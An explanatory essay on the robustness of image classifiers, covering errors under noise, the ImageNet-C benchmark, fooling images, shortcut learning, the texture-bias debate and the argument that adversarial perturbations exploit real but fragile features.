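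The networks also made different mistakes from people. At a noise width of 0.35, people still got nearly half of the pictures right and spread their answers across the categories. AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.32% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 85.71%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.50%. In a weighted sum, noise that averages zero would raise the lead of "bottle" as often as it lowered it, so a picture of something else would get that label less than half of the time. Heavy noise must therefore push the scores of the two "bottle" networks in a consistent direction. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks may treat noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. They didn't test this explanation, and the effect depends on the network, since VGG-16 mostly answered "dog".

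Comparing people with networks trained on clean photographs may be unfair, because people have seen snow, fog and bad television reception. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) addressed this objection by training networks on distorted pictures from the start. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, which showed that these networks could recognise objects in heavy noise.

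But the skill didn't carry over to other kinds of noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at about chance level on uniform noise, the kind used in the 2017 experiment. The reverse was also true. The researchers then trained networks on eight kinds of picture at once, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. These networks got only 11–14% right on the missing kind, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on it. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. The researchers didn't formally test people on salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that they would do about equally well on both.

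### ImageNet-C and newer models

Results like these led to ImageNet-C, a benchmark of damage that a classifier might meet in ordinary use. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the benchmark, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression, and none depends on the network being tested. The benchmark measures average performance rather than the worst case, which robust accuracy measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on its corruptions because the aim is to test how a network copes with unfamiliar damage.

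For each corruption c, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities s and divide by AlexNet's total:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score that counts only the errors added by corruption. ResNet was no real improvement over AlexNet on that score, so the newer networks were better on corrupted images mostly because they were better on all images.

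Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on images with Gaussian noise and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise themselves but 10% on the published files, which use JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. In one case, the predicted label changed from "space shuttle" at 99% confidence to "submarine" at 52%. No one had searched for that change, so an almost invisible alteration can flip a label without an adversary, at least when the image is already noisy.

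Results are less consistent for newer vision-language models, which take an image together with text, such as a question, and answer in words. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training collections already contain such images. Noise, snow and some kinds of blur affect them more. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that models often performed well despite severe noise and compression, but that resampling an image to a larger size or slightly distorting its geometry could lower scores by up to 34 percentage points. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) found that JPEG compression and motion blur sharply reduced performance. The studies used different models and tasks, which may account for some of the disagreement.

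These figures cover only models, so they don't show whether vision-language models have caught up with people. The 2018 experiments compared people with networks, and the gap closed for distortions that a network had trained on. A fair comparison on unfamiliar distortions would need people and current models to classify the same images. A model also needs to recognise when an image is too damaged to read. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) asked three older models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, to state their confidence as images became more corrupted. In one example, Claude 3 Opus's stated confidence fell as the blur increased but remained too high. These models give their confidence as a percentage in their written answers, whereas an image classifier's confidence comes from its softmax output.

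### Meaningless images with confident labels

The failures so far start with a picture of something, but the fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) show no object. Some look like static and others like abstract patterns. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes images at random and keeps a changed image if the network assigns some label to it with more confidence than to any earlier image.

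In the first version, the images began as random pixel values and still looked like static at the end. A digit classifier assigned these images to particular digits with 99.99% confidence after fewer than 50 rounds of selection. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across ImageNet's 1,000 labels was only 21.59%, although the images for 45 labels reached at least 99%. Because a long search produced these images, they don't show that AlexNet would label ordinary static with high confidence.

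The second version built images from simple mathematical functions of each pixel's position, which tend to produce symmetry and repetition. It was far more successful, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of the patterns contain something viewers can recognise once they know the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has a starfish's orange and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When the experimenters removed some of the repeated elements, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized details more than the overall structure of objects.

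The patterns are better evidence about features than the static is. Red stitching helps distinguish baseballs from other objects, and AlexNet apparently gave it a lot of weight even when the image contained no ball. Some of the patterns also worked on a second network. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did. That is far more than chance would produce with 1,000 labels, but most of the images still got their label only from the network they had evolved for.

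The researchers' main explanation is that a classifier learns only to separate the labels from one another. It divides up the whole space of possible images, including vast regions that contain no photographs, so an image deep inside the "baseball" region can get a high score without resembling any training image. When they retrained the ImageNet network with 9,000 patterns under an added label for fooling images, its median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 images that people had bred with the same kind of pattern generator to look like real things. It had learned to recognise the style of the patterns, not whether a picture shows an object. Retraining did not help the digit classifier. After 15 rounds, the algorithm still found meaningless images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence.

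## Shortcuts: rules that work only on familiar data

The network that Nguyen and colleagues retrained to spot fooling images relied on a rule based on the style of one pattern generator. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of rule a shortcut, meaning one that passes tests on familiar data but fails when conditions change and the intended task doesn't. The change in conditions can be of any kind, whereas a non-robust feature is one that a small perturbation can reverse.

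### Stars and moons

To demonstrate a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network accurately classified new pictures arranged the same way. When position no longer predicted the label, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the object's position and ignore its shape.

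A network could have classified the training pictures correctly using at least three rules: the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels. Counting white pixels would have worked because the moons were smaller than the stars. Answering "star" whenever any pixel is white fails even on the training pictures, since they all have white pixels, and a memorised list of those pictures doesn't help with a new one.

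| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | Objects moved | Objects resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise the training pictures | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Use the location | works | works | fails | works |
| Count the white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Use the shape | works | works | works | works |

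Geirhos and colleagues group the rules a classifier could learn into nested sets. Only some of these rules fit the training data. Fewer also pass the usual test on new data from the same source, and fewer still work when conditions change. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the usual test but fail when conditions change.

A test under changed conditions can still miss a shortcut. A network that works after the objects have moved may be counting white pixels, which only a change in the objects' size would reveal. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people want the classifier to do. Geirhos and colleagues call the desired rule the "intended solution" and accept that people choose it. If someone wanted a detector for objects in the top right or bottom left, location would be the intended rule and shape would be the shortcut.

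### Why training finds shortcuts

In the stars-and-moons pictures, the location rule and the shape rule can both bring the loss close to zero. The loss does not favour shape, and the pictures do not indicate that the experimenters intended the classifier to use it. More pictures with the same arrangement would not help, because location would predict the label in those too.

The network then learns whichever rule is easier to find. Location is easy for a network that starts from raw pixels, because a single weighted sum can classify the images, with positive weights in the two corners where stars appear and negative weights in the other two. Recognising the points of a star wherever it appears takes several layers of computation.

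The usual loss function also makes it hard for a second rule to catch up. This function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct label. With two labels, the rate at which the loss falls as the correct label's lead increases is

1 − p,

where p is the confidence in the correct label. At 50% confidence the rate is 0.5. If the location rule has already produced a lead of 5, confidence is 99.3% and the rate is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Any change to the weights that would make the network respond to shape now brings almost no reduction in the loss. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly list the loss function among four things that determine which rule a network learns, along with its architecture, its training data and the optimisation procedure.

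A network's architecture makes some cues harder to use. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that such a network could not have used the location shortcut. In a small preprint, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to images from four collections, including CIFAR-10, and placed it so that its position revealed the label. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the patch but much lower without it. Vision transformers, which compare regions from across the image, depended on the patch most, and convolutional networks depended on it least. This ranking may differ for cues that don't consist purely of position. Larger learning rates, which change the weights more at each training step, also increased dependence on the patch.

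### Predictive cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether networks simply prefer the most reliable cue. If they did, a shortcut would be dangerous only when it predicted the label at least as well as the intended cue. The paper separates a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input.

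They built artificial data in which each example had one of two labels and started as two numbers, a core cue z_c and a shortcut cue z_s. The sign of the core cue matched the label 90% of the time. The sign of the shortcut cue matched it less often, or at most equally often. The network received the two cues mixed into a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_c · z_c · w_c + α_s · z_s · w_s,

where w_c and w_s are fixed random directions and the two α's control how strongly each cue appears. Raising α_s makes the shortcut cue more available but adds no information, because anyone who knew the two directions could recover both cues exactly at any setting.

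Some use of the weaker cue is reasonable, so Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut cue minus the best classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. When both cues were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut cue was available enough, they relied more on it than on the more predictive cue. In one example, the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased, while models that computed only weighted sums showed little bias.

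A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer points the same way. Let μ be the distance between a cue's average for either label and the midpoint between the labels, in standard deviations. If the network uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, it is more sensitive to the shortcut cue whenever

α_s · μ_s > α_c · μ_c.

A 90% predictive cue has a μ of about 1.28, and an 85% predictive cue has a μ of about 1.04. The formula therefore predicts a bias toward the weaker cue once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The proof relies on several approximations, and the inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The same analysis shows no bias in a network without the non-linear function.

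Hermann and colleagues then turned the two cues into pictures. Each picture showed a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each shape carried one cue. When both cues were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it grew relative to the square. At a size ratio of 4, the network favoured the circle even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, so this effect of size may help explain why networks use them so readily.

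### Birds, cows and hospitals

Hermann and colleagues tested that idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pictured against water or land. They chose training pictures so that the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. They then tested a ResNet-18 on pictures where the background matched the type of bird and on pictures where it didn't.

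As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose on the matching pictures and fell sharply on the conflicting ones. The statistically best classifier would have changed far less, because when one cue is right 99% of the time, a second adds little. The network therefore gave the background more weight than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on the conflicting pictures. These gains are stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because each change weakened the suspected cue and left the bird in place.

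In the best-known example of the same problem, networks that appear to recognise cows well fail when the cow is on a beach (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018, cited by Geirhos and colleagues). Another network captioned a lush, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep. Such failures can occur even when the training photographs are collected without mistakes, because cows really do spend most of their time on grass. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but their accuracy suffers much less when those surroundings are missing.

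Zech and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier that detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but performed surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that radiographers place in the picture. Because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, the model could predict the disease reasonably well from the hospital alone.

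Suppose, for example, that hospitals A and B each supply half of the X-rays, and that 80% of A's patients have pneumonia but only 10% of B's do. A classifier that labels every X-ray from A "pneumonia" and every X-ray from B "healthy" is right 85% of the time, compared with 55% for one that always answers "healthy". It would do equally well on new patients from the same two hospitals. But it would have no basis for labeling X-rays from hospital C, which carry a different token, and even at hospital A it couldn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

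Differences in machines or patients, rather than the token, could explain the model's poor results at new hospitals. The model's ability to identify the hospital makes the shortcut a likely explanation, but a network can contain information that it hardly uses for its answer. Covering the token to see whether the prediction changes would be a more direct test.

### The tank detector

Lectures and popular accounts often illustrate shortcuts with another story. The army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and the network gets every test picture right. Then someone notices that all the tanks were photographed on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

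This story has no good source. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions going back to 1992 and found that they contradict one another. In some, the network detects clouds, and in others the time of day, the trees, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The versions also disagree about whether it was separating tanks from forest, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. Branwen thinks the story probably began in the 1960s, when Edward Fredkin stood up at a conference and asked a speculative question about some early neural network research. According to Branwen, the researchers had built their training set in a way that avoided the problem.

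A similar story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them is true, but people often leave out that Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained the network badly on purpose. They wanted to find out whether people would notice the fault when they saw an explanation of its answers. The experiment shows that a network can learn to use snow, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

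### A cat with an elephant's skin

The grass and the metal token are separate from the thing the classifier is meant to recognise. Researchers have argued most about a cue on the object itself, the texture of its surface. Networks do much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little texture, but such pictures also look unlike anything in ImageNet. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture point to different labels. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.)

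The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories, all on white backgrounds, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. A style-transfer algorithm then redrew the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 images. One shows a cat with an elephant's skin, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Ten people saw the same images briefly and picked one of the 16 categories for each. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

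The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. In a control experiment, another ten people still showed a substantial preference for shape when told to ignore the shapes and choose the texture's category.

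To find out whether the preference came from the training images, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape share of 81%. It also ranked the correct label among its top five for 82.6% of ordinary ImageNet images, without training on any. By the same measure, a network trained on ordinary images scored only 16.4% on repainted ones. The same kind of network can evidently learn to rely on either shape or texture, but ordinary ImageNet does little to make it learn shape, which is harder. A network that can combine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, still scored 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. When trained and tested on repainted images, it scored 10.0%.

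Geirhos and colleagues also concluded that relying on shape makes a network more robust. The network trained only on repainted images did better than the ordinary one on most distortions they tested. But on ImageNet-C its mean corruption error was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on both ordinary and repainted images reduced the error to 69.3, so the benefit may come from more varied training images rather than a preference for shape.

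### Removing one cue at a time

Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the design of this experiment:

- The transferred textures also contain colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may be a response to something else.
- The algorithm covers the background as well as the object with the texture, which gives the texture's category far more of the image.
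- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The original paper gives some support to the first two objections. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, and they accept that such a region can contain local shapes. For the category "bottle", the texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. In another control, they filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the background white. The networks' bias toward texture was weaker on those images. This would be expected if covering the background with texture in the original images had exaggerated the bias, but the method of making the images had also changed. The experiment in which people tried to ignore shape doesn't answer the objection about the icons, because the paper mentions no change to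 the response screen.

Burgert and colleagues also object to tests that make cues compete, because a classifier may follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict even if it depends more on the other in ordinary photographs. They instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which leaves parts such as wheels and faces largely intact. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

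Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. This time, people chose from a list of category names without icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
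| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture but nearly three-quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. With modern training, the same architecture retained more than twice as much accuracy without local shape, so the weakness is not built into convolutional networks. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, came closest to people. One newer network, MobileNetV3, has not improved.

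These comparisons need care because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture at nearly the same setting, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The figures of 80% and 28% therefore compare removing about half of one cue with removing most of the other. Most of the test photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 retained an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture mattered more than in the 16-category test, but local shape still mattered most in the majority of categories.

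Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely without affecting the others. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some newer networks may have had an advantage because modern training often includes images with missing or rearranged pieces. The human participants saw each picture only briefly and had few categories to choose from, so their results may not reflect ordinary vision.

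Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images from the original experiment and the texture in others. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people often can't tell what a texture is meant to show, the shape share of 95.9% partly reflects what they could recognise.

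The shape share also leaves out the images in which a network recognises neither cue. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, choosing among all their labels, matched the shape in 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%. When the networks could choose only from a small set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages correspond to shape shares of about 16% and 40%, so the apparent preference for texture depends heavily on how one counts the answers. Kim and colleagues also argue that the 2025 suppression test doesn't fully account for fine texture and still relies on ratios.

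Part of the original claim still holds. ImageNet-trained networks of that period depended far more than people on small-scale structure, and changing the training images changed which features they used. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the reliance on texture to ImageNet, not to the design of convolutional networks, so the improvement from modern training fits their account. The evidence no longer supports the claim that these networks recognise objects mainly by surface pattern. Much of what the first experiment counted as texture may have been small pieces of shape, such as an eye or the neck of a bottle.

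Whether relying on texture is a shortcut also depends on the category. Local shape mattered unusually little for some ImageNet categories, including zebras and stone walls. Removing texture from aerial and satellite images sharply reduced the accuracy of networks trained on them. Labels for these images, such as "farmland", describe a surface more than an outline, so a classifier that recognises farmland by its texture may be using the cue that people intended.

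## Non-robust features: the case that perturbations carry real evidence

The perturbation that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon looks like static to people, unlike a visible shortcut such as the texture of farmland. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that many adversarial perturbations change patterns that really do predict the label in ordinary photographs, rather than exploiting a fault in the network. It attributes the vulnerability to models' "sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over a faint pixel pattern that predicts the label equally well. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

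### Useful features and robust features

Their definitions cover a classifier with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images. In words, f tends to be positive for images labelled +1 and negative for images labelled −1. The feature is robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

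E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A feature is robust if it still points to the right label on average after an attacker changes every image, within the allowed perturbation size, to push the feature as far as possible towards the wrong label. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but no longer points to the right label on average under this attack.

Suppose two independent cues distinguish staplers (+1) from laptops (−1). An outline cue averages +1 for staplers and −1 for laptops, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A faint pixel pattern averages +0.1 for staplers and −0.1 for laptops, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The cues are equally reliable, and after scaling, each has a usefulness of 0.89. If an attacker can move either cue by 0.2, the outline's usefulness falls only to 0.72, but the pattern's falls to −0.89, which means it now predicts the wrong label as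 strongly as it predicted the right one before the attack.

The most accurate classifier uses both cues. If their values are normally distributed, it gives the outline a weight of 4 and the pattern a weight of 40, and it labels 99.8% of objects correctly. Shifting the pattern by 0.2 is then enough to make "stapler" and "laptop" equally likely for a typical stapler. A classifier that uses only the outline can withstand a shift of up to 1 on a typical stapler, but it is right only 97.7% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for normally distributed data, a classifier is vulnerable where a change that is small by the attacker's measure is large compared with the natural variation in the data. They also prove that adversarial training makes the classifier treat such fragile cues as less certain than they are.

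In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for useful but fragile features in CIFAR-10 images of frogs and trucks. Goh broke the images down into basic patterns, from coarse to fine, and measured how useful and how fragile each one was. The finest patterns were the most fragile but the least useful, and no single pattern was both fragile and clearly useful. However, adding up many weak, fragile patterns produced a feature that was both.

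Goh also found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful cue with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though only the robust part carries evidence. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) calls the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the real data. The case for non-robust features therefore depends more on the experiments than on the definition.

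### Training on images that look mislabelled

The central experiment tests whether a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. They chose a new label for each training image and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign that label.
3. They stored the perturbed image under its new label. A picture that plainly shows a bird might now be filed under "cat".
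4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, again in the ordinary way.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The perturbations had a maximum Euclidean length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length would change each pixel value by about 2 steps out of 255. In one version, the researchers drew each new label at random. In the other, they moved every label to the next one on the list, so all birds were labeled "cat" and all deer were labeled "dog". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts many of ImageNet's animal labels into nine groups, such as "dog" and "insect".

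| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed-label version, every training image had the wrong label, yet the new network correctly labelled more than 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

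The fixed-label version is the stricter test because the visible object is misleading. With random labels, a picture labeled "cat" is as likely to show a ship as a bird, so the visible object doesn't help predict the label and the network can ignore it without losing accuracy. With fixed labels, every picture labeled "cat" shows a bird. A network could fit the whole training set by learning what birds look like, but it would then label ordinary birds "cat" and misclassify almost every test image. To do well, it has to rely on the perturbations even though a much more visible cue is available.

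The network in the fixed-label version gave ordinary CIFAR-10 images their correct label 43.7% of the time and the label the fixed rule assigns to the visible object 16.2% of the time, so it relied more on what it had learned from the perturbations than on what it had learned from the visible objects. This preference weakened or reversed when Nakkiran repeated the experiment with larger perturbation budgets and only 10 steps of PGD. With a Euclidean limit of 2.5, the two figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. With a limit of 8/255 per value, they were 23.7% and 40.4%.

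### A training set without the fragile cues

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

For each CIFAR-10 training image, the researchers recorded the values in the robust network's last layer before the label scores. They then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image until the network produced nearly the same values, and gave the result the first image's label. Any cue that the robust network does not use should still match the randomly chosen image, so it should be unrelated to the label. This assumes that adjusting the cues the network uses leaves the other cues unchanged, which the researchers could not check directly. As a control, they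 built a second set the same way, using an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| How the network was trained | Unaltered images | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

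The robust set contained no adversarial examples, but the network trained on it classified nearly half of the test images correctly under the weaker attack. The control network did slightly better on unaltered images but had almost no resistance to attack. Both networks were trained the same way, so the training images must account for the difference. Adversarial training still produced a far more robust network than training on the robust set did.

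### Checking the inference

The argument from the relabelled images to non-robust features has these parts:

- The perturbations are too small to change the cues that people use, so a bird filed under "cat" still has a bird's robust features.
- A network that learned only from those features in the fixed-label set would label ordinary birds "cat" and score close to zero.
- The new network did much better than chance, so it learned something that predicts the correct labels of ordinary photographs.
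- Only the perturbations connected the new labels with real members of those categories.
- The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the label in ordinary images. The first network must be sensitive to them too, because they changed its answers.

Small perturbations might leak some robust evidence into the images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019) illustrates this with a robust cue that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can move by 0.1. With random labels, the cue is at first unrelated to the new label, but every perturbation pushes it slightly in that label's direction. Over thousands of images, this leaves a weak but consistent signal. With swapped labels, a cat labeled "dog" still has a value of 0.9, so the network wrongly learns to associate positive values with dogs.

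*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the leak by training a weighted-sum classifier on only ten features, all provably robust. Trained on the random-label set, it correctly labelled 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Some of the 63.3% in the original experiment may therefore come from leaked robust cues, and a more complex classifier might have found more of them. On the fixed-label set, Goh's classifier scored 6.81%, below chance, so leakage doesn't seem to explain the original experiment's 43.7%.

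The fixed-label experiment also addresses Goh's contaminated features, which mix a useful part with a useless, fragile one. If the perturbations had reversed only the fragile part, the useful part would still have matched the original object. The new network would have learned to associate that useful part with the wrong label and failed the test.

In another control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations. When every class was relabeled as a fixed other class, the new network gave 5.8% of ordinary images their correct labels and 65.5% the shifted labels. So without effective perturbations, the new network learns the visible objects, as it should if the argument is right.

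Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions whether the perturbations matter. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, with the first network's wrong labels, still labelled 49.7% of the test images correctly. In another experiment, a digit classifier assigned digits to pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained on the clothes and their assigned digits then classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly. Wallace concludes that training on a network's mistakes indirectly copies the network, a process known as distillation.

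Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying useful features from one network to another is what they claim happened. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that mistake would learn the same association, which would help it classify many real frogs correctly. The labels in Wallace's experiments also carried information about the first network, because they came from its predictions. In the fixed-label experiment, the labels followed a fixed rule, so information about the first network could enter only through the perturbations. Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from data that looks like nonsense even when the images are unperturbed, so the original experiment isn't important merely because its result is surprising.

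Ilyas and colleagues found that the new networks also succeeded on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected separately. The network trained on random labels scored 55%, and the one trained on fixed labels scored 44%. Their success is therefore not just an accident of the original CIFAR-10 test set, which researchers have reused for years. These patterns also predict labels in other photographs, at least those of a similar kind.

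I think the checks together support the central claim for perturbations that PGD finds in ordinarily trained networks, but not for every adversarial example. Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one network, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned almost nothing about ordinary ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like these, which exploit quirks of one model, "adversarial bugs".

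### Why perturbations transfer

The feature account offers a simple explanation of transfer. If faint patterns predict the label in the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns will mislead all the networks. The account would also explain why different models so often choose the same wrong label, since a perturbation that adds real evidence for "gibbon" should lead any network that uses that evidence towards "gibbon".

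Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-label images made with the ResNet-50. The designs that reached higher accuracy on ordinary photographs after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally instead. The pattern was the same when only the intended wrong label counted as a successful attack. Five designs is a small sample, but Nakkiran's perturbations fit the trend, since new networks neither learned from them nor were fooled by them.

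The account also fits two earlier findings. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the patterns in universal perturbations, which change the labels of many unrelated photographs, are non-robust features. They also expect random noise to damage non-robust features more than robust ones, which would help explain why networks make errors in noise. The geometric link between noise and adversarial examples depends on those errors but doesn't explain them.

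*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers and found that PGD perturbations transferred only weakly between ordinary ones. They transferred better between robust ones, even when the designs differed. This is harder to reconcile with shared non-robust features being the whole explanation, because ordinary networks should then share many of them. However, transfer between ordinary networks can be strong. In Nakkiran's experiment, PGD perturbations limited to 8/255 made a separately trained ResNet-18 give the intended wrong label 52.1% of the time.

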